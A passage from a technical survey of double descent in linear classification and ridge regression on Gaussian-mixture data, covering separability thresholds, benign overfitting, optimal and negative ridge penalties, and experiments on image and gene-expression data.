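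1. Take a unit vector b whose cosine with μ is a. Example i has the score am + gᵢ, where gᵢ is standard Gaussian, so it falls short of zero by max(0, −am − gᵢ).
2. The part of b perpendicular to μ is still free, and the fit can use it to raise scores. In the easier problem, these corrections can have a total squared size of up to (1 − a²)p.
3. The data are separable if the corrections can cover all the shortfalls for some a.

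The threshold is therefore

γ* = min over a of E[max(0, −am − g)²]/(1 − a²).

For m = 0 the minimum is at a = 0 and equals 1/2, in agreement with Cover. Other values are:

| Distance of each centre from zero (m) | Threshold γ* | Examples per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.003 | about 300 |

Deng and colleagues also study a logistic model, in which the inputs come from a single Gaussian centered at zero and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀη)) for an unknown vector η. The threshold for p/n is again at most 1/2 and depends on the strength of the signal. For least squares, the threshold is p/n = 1 in both data models.

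Kini and Thrampoulidis point out that a least-squares fit may classify every training example correctly well before p = n. The peak still occurs at p = n, because that is where the squared loss reaches zero.

### Past the threshold

When the data aren't separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to its unique minimiser, the maximum-likelihood estimate. When the data are separable, the coefficients grow without bound, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the separating hyperplane through the origin that is farthest from its nearest training example. This convergence to the maximum-margin classifier is the counterpart of gradient descent on the squared loss converging to the minimum-norm solution.

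The error of the maximum-margin classifier follows from the same accounting. Every score now has to reach a margin c instead of zero. The largest c for which some a satisfies

E[max(0, c − am − g)²] = (1 − a²)γ

is the limiting margin, and that a gives the error Q(am). For m = 2 the formulas give:

| γ | Least squares | Maximum margin | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
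| 0.5 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 7.0% | 3.7% |
| 1.1 | 30% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 8.2% | 5.1% |
| 3.2 | 10.8% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% |

The maximum-margin error varies smoothly through γ = 1. It is 4.8% at the separability threshold, γ = 0.048, and rises slowly as γ increases. With a fixed signal, the logistic curve has a kink at its threshold but no second descent. Least squares is more accurate at γ = 0.1, where the data are already separable but p is far below n. At γ = 10, the two methods are almost equally accurate.

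### Features that add signal

The logistic error curve has a second descent when larger models include more of the signal. Deng and colleagues suppose that an input has d features and the model uses the first p. In their simplest version every feature separates the clusters equally well, so m² = r²p/d, where r is the distance of each centre from zero in all d features. For mixtures they compared the formulas with simulations of 200 examples and 600 features, averaged over 500 datasets, for r² of 1, 4 and 10. In every case the error fell again past the separability threshold and reached its lowest value there.

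For least squares this version has a remarkably simple curve. Let c = r²n/d, so that m² = cγ. The error becomes

Q(c√(γ(1 − γ)/(1 + c))) for γ < 1,

Q(c√((γ − 1)/(1 + c))) for γ > 1.

Below the threshold, the error curve is a symmetric U with its minimum at γ = 1/2. Above the threshold, the error keeps falling as features are added, and from γ = 1.25 on it is lower than at the bottom of the U. Kini and Thrampoulidis simulated 500 examples with 2,500 features and found that the formulas matched the results. For r = 2, one of their settings, the best model below the threshold misclassifies 38% of new points, and the model with all 2,500 features misclassifies 11.7%.

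If the first features carry most of the signal, the conclusion can reverse. The second version in both papers is m² = r²(1 − (1 + γ)^(−k)), the same rule that Hastie and colleagues used for omitted features. For mixtures with r = 1 and k = 5, Deng and colleagues found the lowest error below the separability threshold. Above the threshold, the error curve could form a second U. In the case they plotted, the suitably normalised margin changed steadily with γ and did not show this U, so classical error bounds based on the margin would not show it either.

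On logistic-model data with k = 2, Deng and colleagues ran both gradient descent and a direct maximum-margin solver on 500 simulated datasets with 150 features. Once the data were separable, the results of the two methods matched each other and the theory.

Kini and Thrampoulidis compared the error curves for logistic loss and least squares. Below the separability threshold the errors were almost indistinguishable, and for p above n the logistic loss was always better in their plots. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of p. But depending on the data, least squares sometimes had the lowest error over all p. More training data could also increase the error. For logistic-model data with equally useful features and p close to d/2, least squares did best with the smallest of three training sets, n = d/5, and worst with the largest, n = 3d/5, where p is close to n.

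### Strong regularisation

Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, prove formulas for any convex loss with a ridge penalty, an intercept and clusters of unequal size. Their equations determine a handful of numbers:

- the overlap of the fitted coefficients with μ, their length and the intercept, which together fix the test error;
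- the pull q of a single example on the fit, as in the derivation of the ridge risk;
- three further numbers that summarise how strongly the whole training set pushes the coefficients towards μ, how much noise it adds and how much it resists movement.

The loss enters in one place only. Suppose that a fit without example i would give it the score h. Including the example moves its score to the v that minimises

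(v − h)²/(2q) + ℓ(v),

where ℓ is the loss. For the squared loss this divides the error by 1 + q, the same rule as in regression. For the hinge loss, the score rises by at most q, and only if h is below 1. Averaging this step over the Gaussian distribution of h closes the system. The replica method gives the same equations, so this is a case where a rigorous proof confirms it.

For two equal clusters with m = 1, the solution has a peak at p = n for least squares and a kink at the separability threshold for the hinge and logistic losses. Simulations with 1,000 features match this solution. When the data aren't separable, unregularised least squares beats unregularised logistic regression. Mai and Liao proved in 2019 that no other unregularised convex loss does better than least squares for equal clusters in this regime.

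Adding a penalty smooths out the peak and the kink, and for equal clusters a stronger penalty is always better. In the limit of an infinite penalty, the error equals the lowest possible value, for any loss with a finite second derivative at zero. A very strong penalty keeps all the scores close to zero, where the loss is nearly a straight line. Every example then pushes the coefficients equally hard in the direction yᵢxᵢ, so the fit points along the average

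(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

This average estimates μ without inverting any matrix, so small singular values don't matter. Its coefficients are too small for accurate regression, but classification uses only the sign of the prediction, which doesn't depend on their scale.

This result doesn't hold when the clusters are unequal in size. The penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, so as the coefficients shrink to zero, the intercept alone determines the predictions, and the classifier assigns every point to the larger cluster. If the smaller cluster has 40% of the data, the error approaches 40%. For unequal clusters, the best penalty is finite, and neither the squared nor the logistic loss reaches the lowest possible error.

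The result for equal clusters requires exact balance. With 49.9% of the data in one cluster, the limiting error still goes to 49.9% as the penalty goes to infinity. A finite sample from two equal clusters rarely has the same number of points from each, and in the simulations of Mignacco and colleagues even the equal mixture had a high error when the penalty was large enough. They suggest choosing the penalty by cross-validation. Another option is to take the direction from the average of the yᵢxᵢ and set the intercept separately, which reaches the lowest possible error for clusters of any size.

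### More clusters, other covariances

*Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to any fixed number K of clusters with arbitrary means and covariances, and to any convex loss and penalty. The classifier now has one coefficient vector and one intercept per cluster, and picks the cluster with the highest score.

The scalars in the equations become small vectors and matrices, one set for each cluster. For a new point from cluster k, the K scores are jointly Gaussian, and the equations give their means and K × K covariance. A second K × K matrix replaces the pull q. The loss again enters through a one-example problem, and the penalty through a similar problem for the coefficients. The test error is the probability that a wrong cluster's score is highest. The training error is computed from the same Gaussian scores after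 the one-example step has changed them.

The earlier proofs relied on comparing Gaussian processes, and nobody had adapted that technique to several coefficient vectors that interact through the loss. Loureiro and colleagues instead build an iterative algorithm that converges to the fit, and they can track its behaviour exactly at every step.

The theorem requires positive definite covariances, which excludes the clusters with empty directions that produce several peaks. It also requires either a strictly convex objective or a strictly convex loss with an ℓ₁ penalty, so it covers interpolating fits only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. It assumes that the equations have exactly one solution.

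Loureiro and colleagues solved the equations for two to five equal clusters, using a tiny penalty and the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. The test error had a kink where the training error reached zero. With more clusters, the data stayed separable up to a larger number of examples per feature, because each cluster had fewer points.

When two equal clusters have noise variances of 0.1 and 0.01, the best ridge penalty is finite, whereas it is infinite for equal variances. The earlier equations suggest a reason. The average of the yᵢxᵢ gives the noisy examples as much weight as the precise ones. Under a finite penalty, noisy examples have a larger pull q, and dividing their errors by 1 + q reduces their weight.

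In the third application, only 10% of the features differ between the clusters. An ℓ₁ penalty clearly outperformed a ridge penalty when the informative features were no noisier than the rest, and the two performed similarly otherwise. When the informative features had a tenth of the others' variance and there were few examples, the best ℓ₁ penalty was vanishingly small, so interpolation worked best.

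### Benign overfitting in classification

Overfitting by the minimum-norm fit is never benign in regression with isotropic inputs, but it can be in classification. When p is much larger than n, the classification error of least squares is close to Q(m²/√(m² + p/n)), which goes to zero if m⁴ grows faster than p/n.

With 100 examples, 10,000 features and m = 6, the average prediction for a point in the positive cluster is 0.26 instead of 1, so the fit is a poor estimate of the label. But the prediction has the wrong sign for only about 0.1% of new points.

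Randomly flipping some training labels does limited damage. If a share f is flipped, the fitted signal is multiplied by 1 − 2f, and the flips act as independent noise of variance 4f(1 − f). With f = 10% in the same example, the fit reproduces every wrong label but misclassifies only about 1% of new points. With m = 10, the misclassification rate is below one in a million. The 10,000 features absorb the wrong labels just as many weak features absorbed the response noise in regression.

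Cao et al. (2021) and Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) analysed benign overfitting for Gaussian and sub-Gaussian mixtures (sub-Gaussian tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's). *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework* (Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen, 2025) studies two clusters whose noise varies more in some directions than in others, at finite n and p instead of in the limit.

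Overfitting can also be benign for classification but harmful for regression on the same inputs. In *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, Liu and Xia (2026) use a hidden Gaussian score as the regression response and its sign as the class label. The inputs come from a single Gaussian, not a mixture, and the classifier is minimum-norm least squares on the labels. The paper compares fitting two blocks of features separately with fitting them together. In one construction, overfitting is harmful for both tasks with either block alone, and joining the blocks makes it benign for classification only. In another, overfitting is benign for both tasks with either block alone, and joining the blocks makes it harmful for regression only. Classification success depends on how much of the signal survives the fit relative to the contamination from other features, whereas the paper's guarantee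 for regression depends on the whole spectrum of the covariance.

### Refitting on the model's own predictions

An analyst who suspects that some labels are wrong can use self-distillation, which means fitting a classifier, replacing the labels with its predictions and fitting again. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, analyse this method for two clusters with randomly flipped labels, tuning the penalty at every round. Their formulas come from the replica method and have no rigorous proof, but simulations agree with them.

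Most of the benefit came from correcting wrong labels. When no labels were flipped, one extra round of least squares lowered the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. When some were flipped, replacing the labels with hard predictions of +1 or −1 worked nearly as well as using graded predictions. The gain was largest for datasets of moderate size, because the first fit is too weak to correct labels when the dataset is small, and there is little left to correct when it is large.

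Repeating the process indefinitely can destroy the classifier. Takanami and colleagues show that, with equal clusters and very strong penalties, the error of the linear version tends to 50% if γ exceeds m⁴. The reason is visible in the algebra. A strongly penalised fit points along the average of label times input, and if the labels are the previous predictions xᵢᵀb, that average is Σ̂b. Each round therefore multiplies the coefficients by the sample covariance, and they turn towards its leading eigenvector whatever the original labels were. In the proportional limit this eigenvector is related to μ only if m⁴ is above γ, in which case the final error is

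Q(√((m⁴ − γ)/(m² + γ))).

With m² = 2 and 40% of the labels flipped, the formulas for strong penalties give:

| γ | First fit | After many rounds | Fit to correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 35% | 16% | 12% |
| 5 | 43% | 50% | 22% |

Takanami and colleagues recommend stopping after a few rounds, when the overlap with μ is greatest. This did nearly as well as the best schedule they found. When the clusters are unequal in size, they advise keeping the intercept from the first fit, because strong penalties distort it in later rounds.

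## How a ridge penalty removes the peak

In classification with two equal clusters, a stronger penalty was always better because only the sign of the prediction counted. In regression, the size of the coefficients also matters, so the penalty has to limit the effect of noise without shrinking the signal too much.

### A cap on noise amplification

Least squares multiplies the noise along each singular direction by 1/s. Adding λ‖b‖² to the averaged loss changes the fit to

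β̂ = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ² + nλ) (uⱼᵀy) vⱼ.

The new factor, s/(s² + nλ), is close to 1/s when s is well above √(nλ) and about s/(nλ) when s is well below it, so it goes to zero with s. It is largest at s = √(nλ), where it equals 1/(2√(nλ)). But with the penalty, the fit recovers only a fraction s²/(s² + nλ) of the signal along each direction.

The two nearly parallel inputs (1, 2) and (1, 2.1) had singular values of about 3.2 and 0.031 and a variance of 1,041σ². With nλ = 0.08, the factor for the weak direction drops from 32 to 0.38, and the variance drops to 0.24σ². For β = (5, 0), the bias rises from zero to 19.7, almost the same as the 20 from fitting the first input alone. The penalty in effect discards the second input, which added little except noise. If σ² = 1, the excess risk falls from 1,041 to 20.

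The cap also limits the total variance. Each squared factor is at most 1/(4nλ), so

V ≤ σ² tr(M)/(4nλ),

where M is the second-moment matrix of the test inputs. This holds for every data matrix X, so a fixed positive penalty makes every peak finite, including the extra ones that mixtures produce.

For single-Gaussian data with isotropic inputs, the κ formulas give the exact limit. Bach solves the equation for κ in closed form:

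κ = ½(λ + γ − 1 + √((λ + γ − 1)² + 4λ)).

At p = n and S = r²/σ² = 5, the results are:

| Penalty λ | Variance | Bias | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 15.3σ² | 0.08σ² | 15.4σ² |
| 0.01 | 4.5σ² | 0.25σ² | 4.8σ² |
| 0.2 | 0.70σ² | 1.09σ² | 1.79σ² |
| 1 | 0.17σ² | 2.24σ² | 2.41σ² |
| very large | 0 | 5σ² | 5σ² |

For small λ, κ is close to √λ at p = n, and the variance is about σ²/(2√λ). Making the penalty a hundred times smaller therefore makes the peak only ten times higher.

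### The best penalty

The minimum at λ = 0.2 follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the coefficients are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance r²/p, and the noise is Gaussian. Given the training data, the probability density of β at a point b is proportional to

exp(−‖y − Xb‖²/(2σ²) − p‖b‖²/(2r²)).

The most probable b minimises ‖y − Xb‖² + (σ²p/r²)‖b‖². This is ridge regression with

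λ = σ²p/(r²n) = γ/S.

The density is Gaussian, so its highest point is also its mean. For any new input, no estimator has a lower expected squared error than this posterior mean. The derivation treats X as given, so the result holds whether the rows came from one Gaussian or from a mixture. If β and the noise aren't Gaussian but have the same means and covariances, ridge with the same λ still has the lowest average error among estimators that are linear in y, because the average error of such estimators depends only on those means and covariances.

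Minimum-norm least squares is the limit of this estimator as σ² goes to zero. It is the right fit if we are certain that the responses contain no noise, and applying it to noisy responses produces the peak. *Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) argues that measures of model complexity that ignore the prior on the coefficients leave out much of what produces the second descent.

*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) derives the limiting risk for identically distributed inputs with almost any covariance and random β. It shows that λ = γ/S is optimal whatever the covariance, and that the test error at that penalty, including noise, is σ²κ/λ. Bigot and colleagues prove that the same λ is optimal for every variance profile. In their simulations with 400 examples, 600 features and r = σ = 1, the error differs between profiles but is always lowest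 at λ = 1.5. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) shows that the optimal λ also stays the same when the test inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs.

For isotropic inputs and S = 5, the excess risk is:

| γ | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = γ/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00σ² | 0.93σ² | 0.74σ² |
| 0.9 | 9.0σ² | 3.9σ² | 1.59σ² |
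| 1 | infinite | 4.8σ² | 1.79σ² |
| 1.1 | 10.5σ² | 4.7σ² | 1.98σ² |
| 2 | 3.5σ² | 3.5σ² | 3.11σ² |
| 5 | 4.25σ² | 4.25σ² | 4.19σ² |

A small fixed penalty lowers the peak in test error but leaves a hump, which the best penalty removes. Far above the interpolation threshold, tuning the penalty makes little difference.

A single penalty can also remove several peaks. In the earlier mixture of 700 and 300 examples with separate features, the unpenalised risk is infinite at p = 600, 2.5σ² at p = 1,000 and infinite again at p = 1,400. With λ = σ²p/(r²n), the risks at these values of p are 0.71σ², 1.08σ² and 1.35σ².

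### More data cannot hurt on average

Under the best penalty, the expected squared error of the prediction at a new input x₀, averaged over β and the noise, is

σ² x₀ᵀ(XᵀX + (σ²p/r²) I)⁻¹x₀.

A further training example x adds xxᵀ to XᵀX, which cannot increase this expression. So the average error never rises with more data, at any x₀ and for any X. The new example may come from any cluster, as long as its response follows the same β with the same noise variance. This also follows more directly from the fact that the posterior mean has an average error no larger than that of an estimator that ignores the new example. The penalty on the summed loss, nλ, stays fixed as n grows, so λ shrinks like 1/n.

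This guarantee concerns an average over β. An analyst faces one particular β, and Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove a stronger result for that case. With isotropic Gaussian inputs, the expected error of optimally tuned ridge regression never rises with n, for every fixed β and at every finite n and p. Their proof has two steps:

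1. Isotropic Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so a fixed β gives the same expected error as a randomly oriented one. The excess risk is therefore the average of Σⱼ σ²/(sⱼ² + pσ²/r²), with a sum over all p directions that includes the zero singular values.
2. By interlacing, adding a row to X cannot lower any singular value, so no term of the sum can grow.

The result also holds for any fixed nλ above the optimal value. Nakkiran and colleagues show that for models that use a random projection of the features, the error with a tuned penalty never rises with model size either.

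The theorem doesn't extend to all data. One counterexample is a mixture of two single-point clusters. With probability 0.98, the input is (1, 0) and the response is exactly 1. Otherwise, the input is (0, 1) and the response is +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best λ for each sample size, the expected test error rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. The first coefficient needs almost no shrinkage and the second needs a lot, but the same λ applies to both. The Bayes argument doesn't apply because the noise variance differs between the clusters.

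For Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, the best nλ can depend on n. Nakkiran and colleagues simulated 30 features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1. Without a penalty, the error peaked near both 15 and 30 examples. With a tuned penalty, it only fell as examples were added. They conjectured that this holds for every Gaussian covariance and every β. Patil and colleagues proved it in the proportional limit, for inputs that are a linear transformation of independent numbers. The result also covers clusters that differ only in their means, since they have the same limiting risk as a single Gaussian. It doesn't cover a fixed β with clusters that have different covariances.

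### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The formula λ = γ/S assumes that β has no preferred direction. If β lies along directions in which the inputs vary strongly, γ/S is too large, as happens with two clusters at μ and −μ and β along μ. In the table below, m is again the distance of each cluster centre from zero.

| γ | m² | S | Excess risk at λ = γ/S | At λ = 0 | Best λ | Excess risk there |
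|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.54σ² | 2.39σ² | 0.10 | 2.30σ² |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 8.46σ² | 7.94σ² | −0.06 | 7.75σ² |
| 15.6 | 100 | 0.099 | 3.99σ² | 0.24σ² | −2.3 | 0.23σ² |

In all three rows, no penalty at all beats the formula. In the last two, the best penalty is negative.

The last row has the same second moments as a simulation in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data* (Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, 2020). The simulation used 64 examples and up to 1,000 features, all positively correlated and with equal coefficients. The best penalty became negative at about 600 features. At 1,000 features, the best nλ was −150 in the simulation, and the limiting formula gives −147. According to the formula, this penalty reduces the excess risk by only about 5% compared with no penalty.

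A negative penalty can help because the data may already contain weak features that act as a positive one. Kobak and colleagues prove this by adding q random features, each with variance c/q, to an ordinary regression. As q grows, XXᵀ approaches XXᵀ + cI, and the minimum-norm fit converges to ridge regression with nλ = c. Weak features absorb noise in the same way when overfitting is benign. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that in a model with such noise features, the best additional penalty is the best total penalty minus the amount the features supply, so it can be zero or negative.

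Real data can behave this way. Kobak and colleagues predicted ten chemical measurements in 64 rats from gene expression in liver tissue. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a clearly positive penalty was best. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest cross-validated error for five of the ten measurements.

Below the interpolation threshold, the weak features cannot do this. Patil and colleagues prove that for p < n the best penalty is never negative when test data follow the training distribution. For p > n, they show that it is negative under a condition that depends on how strongly β aligns with the strong directions relative to the noise. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) had already explained the negative penalty theoretically under stricter alignment conditions. Patil and colleagues also find that a change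 in the test distribution can make the best penalty negative, for example when the training inputs are isotropic, p > n and the test inputs vary most along β.

A negative penalty can create a new peak, because the factor s/(s² + nλ) diverges when nλ reaches −s² for the smallest singular value. In an experiment with 64 images of handwritten digits and 2,000 random features, Kobak and colleagues found that nλ ≈ −80 was best for 80 of 100 training sets. For the other 20, the smallest singular value was too small, and the average error diverged for nλ between −100 and 0.

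### Choosing the penalty from the training data

Analysts rarely know r² or σ², so they have to estimate the best λ. Leave-one-out cross-validation needs only one ridge fit, because each left-out error is the ordinary residual multiplied by 1 + qᵢ, where qᵢ is the pull of example i. Generalised cross-validation replaces these separate multipliers with a common one:

G(λ) = (training error)/(1 − d/n)², where d = Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + nλ).

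Here d is the effective number of parameters, which equals p for unpenalised least squares below the threshold and falls as λ grows. The average of 1/(1 + qᵢ) is exactly 1 − d/n, so the criterion is accurate when the pulls are nearly equal, as they are for a single Gaussian and for clusters that differ only in their means.

In the earlier scale mixture the pulls differ, and a penalty doesn't remove the resulting error. At γ = 0.5 and S = 5, the test error at the best penalty is 2.11σ², but the criterion gives 1.64σ². Bigot and colleagues plotted both curves for several variance profiles with 1,000 examples, and the criterion was lowest at a penalty close to, but not equal to, the best one.

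A direct calculation suggests that the choice of λ should be better than that. Averaged over random β and noise, with X fixed, the slope of the criterion is

dG/dλ = (λr²/γ − σ²) × (a positive number),

unless all eigenvalues of XXᵀ are equal, in which case G is flat. The average criterion therefore has its minimum exactly at λ = γ/S for every X, including the scale mixture, where it gets the error wrong by a fifth. A single dataset will miss this value by chance. The limiting formula of Bigot and colleagues also divides d by p, although their definition divides it by n, which would move the minimum whenever p and n differ.

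This result is exact only when β has no preferred direction. If β is aligned with strong features and the clusters differ in covariance, the criterion can select the wrong penalty, so leave-one-out cross-validation is safer.

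## How well the formulas describe real data

Photographs and gene measurements are neither Gaussian nor exact mixtures of Gaussians, so only experiments can show whether the formulas apply to them. Most of these experiments use real inputs but simulate the responses by choosing β, computing xᵀβ for every example and adding noise of known variance. The researchers therefore know r² and σ² and can compare the measured error with the formula. This tests the assumptions about the inputs, but not whether real responses are linear.

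### Why the training error always fits

Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, gave each example a label of +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of its input. They prove that the mean squared training error of least squares tends to 1 − γ below the threshold and to zero above it, for a mixture with any weights, centres and covariances. This is the earlier formula of Pesce and colleagues for noisy linear responses, σ²(1 − γ), with the random labels acting as noise of variance σ² = 1. The result requires only that the inputs have full rank, so it applies to photographs as well as Gaussian data.

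Gerace and colleagues tested three image datasets: the MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Some pixels are always zero, which lowers the rank of the data, so they first transformed the images into full-rank features. The training error of least squares then necessarily followed the Gaussian curve on every dataset.

In Gerace and colleagues' results for other losses and for positive penalties, a mixture has the same training loss as a single Gaussian if its clusters share a covariance, but the losses can differ if they don't. They built an example with two clusters and 900 features in three blocks. One cluster has variances of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 in the blocks, and the other has 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. At moderate penalties, the training loss differed slightly from that of a single Gaussian. The transformed image data matched the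 single Gaussian for both the squared and the hinge loss. Gerace and colleagues suggest this is because the differences were small even in their artificial example, and because the clusters in the transformed images have similar covariances.

A formula that matches the training error on real data may still be wrong about the test error. When p < n, the expected squared error on example i is σ²(1 + qᵢ) if the fit leaves it out and σ²/(1 + qᵢ) if the fit includes it, where qᵢ is the example's pull. The average of 1/(1 + qᵢ) is 1 − p/n for any full-rank data, so the expected training error is always σ²(1 − p/n). The test error is the average of σ²(1 + qᵢ), which is at least σ²/(1 − p/n) and equals it only when all the pulls are the same. The pulls become equal in the limit for a single Gaussian, so its limiting test error is the lowest that any input distribution allows when p < n.

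Pesce and colleagues give an example in which the two errors come apart. In one cluster, with 80% of the data, half the features have variance 0.1 and the other half 1.9. In the other cluster, the variances are swapped. With equal cluster sizes, this mixture would reproduce the single-Gaussian curve, but with unequal sizes the Dyson equation gives these errors, noise included:

| γ | Training error, both | Test error, one Gaussian | Test error, mixture |
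|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75σ² | 1.33σ² | 1.37σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.50σ² | 2.00σ² | 2.37σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.10σ² | 10.0σ² | 17.0σ² |

### Images that behave like one Gaussian

Comparing test errors is therefore more informative. Pesce and colleagues passed MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 through a random feature map, a layer with fixed random weights and 2,000 outputs. They replaced the real labels with ones generated from a random β plus noise of variance 0.3 or 3. With a vanishing penalty and n > p, both the training and test errors followed the curve for N(0, I) data for all three datasets and both noise levels.

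The two noise levels are not independent tests, because least squares has no bias when n exceeds p, so β has no effect on the error and the noise variance only rescales the curve. The match still shows that the pulls of the 2,000-feature inputs are nearly equal. Pesce and colleagues conclude that the random map makes the data resemble a mixture whose clusters share a covariance.

They then tried greyscale CIFAR-10 without a random feature map, using the raw pixels, an orthogonal projection of them or a wavelet scattering transform, which computes fixed texture features. The training error still followed the Gaussian curve, but the test error clearly did not. When n exceeds p, the lower bound on the test error means that it can only deviate upwards. Pesce and colleagues attribute the deviation to clusters with different covariances. The result doesn't prove that CIFAR-10 consists of clusters,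 because photographs that differ in contrast would also have unequal pulls, even if the contrast varied continuously across images.

A positive penalty gives a stricter test, because the error then depends on the covariance and on β. Pesce and colleagues compared ridge regression on CIFAR-10 features, with λ at 0.1, 1 and 10, with the formula for a single Gaussian that has the same second-moment matrix as the features. They did the same for logistic regression on MNIST features. The formula matched the training and test errors in both cases.

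These comparisons all use a random β, which is nearly uncorrelated with the cluster centres. Real labels usually do depend on the cluster, and theory predicts that a single Gaussian without the centres then gives the wrong error. Earlier studies nevertheless found that a single Gaussian agreed well with real labels when they took β to be a vector that reproduces the labels exactly. Pesce and colleagues explain this using two clusters at ±μ and a true β equal to μ. A vector that reproduces the labels of a sample with far fewer examples than features is only weakly aligned with μ, even though the labels depend on μ as strongly as possible. The gap between the mixture and single-Gaussian errors is proportional to the squared alignment. For centres one standard deviation from zero and ten features per example, the gap is about 3% of its value for the true β.

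### Generated images as a mixture

The theorem about replacing real clusters with Gaussian ones in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* also covers images from a conditional generative adversarial network, which turns random Gaussian vectors into realistic images of a requested class. The theorem uses only one Gaussian per class, whereas approximating an arbitrary distribution with small Gaussians requires more and more of them, without limit, as the approximation improves.

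The main condition is still that, within each class, the projection xᵀb is approximately Gaussian for the vectors b that the fit might choose. The others are technical:

1. These projections have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the class means stay bounded.
2. The coefficients stay in a bounded set, and the loss grows at most linearly.
3. The response depends smoothly on a few projections of the input, on independent noise and on the class.

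Under these conditions, the training loss is the same for both kinds of data. For the test error to be the same, the limiting minimum of the training objective must also change smoothly when a small multiple of the test error is added to the objective. The theorem as stated does not cover least squares, because the squared loss grows faster than linearly. The researchers think the result may hold without the technical conditions.

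The main condition has to hold for all candidate vectors at once, because the fitted b depends on the training data. The proof then gradually changes the inputs from generated images to Gaussian ones and shows that the training loss stays the same. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* proves the main condition for a Gaussian mixture passed through a random layer with a smooth activation, provided b spreads its weight over many features. The evidence for trained generative networks is experimental.

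The main experiment used images from a generative network trained on Fashion-MNIST, passed through a random layer with 1,176 outputs. Ridge and logistic regression were trained to separate the odd-numbered clothing classes from the even-numbered ones. The training and test errors were very close to those for a mixture of ten Gaussians. The labels depended on the class, so the agreement doesn't rely on a random β. However, the images were synthetic, and the random layer had mixed their pixels.

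### Digits and genes as clusters

Bigot and colleagues tested their formula on real images without a random layer. As in Dabo and Bigot's experiment, each MNIST digit formed a cluster with its own 784 pixel variances. They fitted minimum-norm least squares to between 78 and 1,568 images, so γ ran from about 10 down to 0.5, with r = σ = 1. They also generated artificial data with independent pixels and the same variances.

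The formula closely matched the error on the artificial data but was far off on the real images. Bigot and colleagues attribute this to correlation between pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a digit tend to be dark or light together, but the formula assumes that they are independent. The model also ignores the differences between the average images of the digits. The variance of each pixel in each cluster was therefore not enough to predict the error, whereas a single Gaussian with the full second-moment matrix worked well on randomly transformed images. Bigot and colleagues expect their results to extend to correlated features, because similar random-matrix results already exist for correlated Gaussian data.

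In the gene-expression experiment of Huang and colleagues, the mixture affected the shape of the curve. Their real data were 9,920 tumour and normal-tissue samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, with expression levels for 20,531 genes. They trained a generative network on these samples and used it to produce 9,920 synthetic ones. The network's last hidden layer has 1,024 units and its output layer is linear, so the synthetic samples vary in at most 1,024 directions.

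They reduced both groups to the 6,144 directions in which the real data vary most and standardised each group separately. The response was a linear function, with equal coefficients, plus noise. For each of several sizes, they then drew 60 training sets from the pool of 19,840 samples. The average test error had two distinct peaks.

Of the 6,144 directions, 1,024 are active in both the synthetic and real groups, and the other 5,120 only in the real group. If half of each training set is synthetic, the counting rule for two clusters suggests that the variance should peak when the synthetic half reaches 1,024 examples (n = 2,048, γ = 3) and again when the real half reaches 5,120 (n = 10,240, γ = 0.6). The rule also explains why the data were reduced to 6,144 directions. With all 20,531 genes, the second peak would need more than 19,000 real samples, about twice as many as were available.

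These peak positions are approximate. In an earlier study of the same type of network, 500 directions carried nearly all the variance of the synthetic samples. Counting only those directions would move the peaks to about γ = 6.1 and γ = 0.54. Huang and colleagues note that the experiment isn't an exact case of their theory. Because the response was artificial, the experiment shows only that pooling real and generated inputs can produce two peaks.

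### Corrupted training data

Real datasets also contain errors that don't look like Gaussian noise. In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) simulated 50 training examples in which up to 20 features affect the response. In one version, Werner added 100 to the responses of 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples. In another, Werner instead added 100 to a tenth of the chosen examples' input values. The test data were clean.

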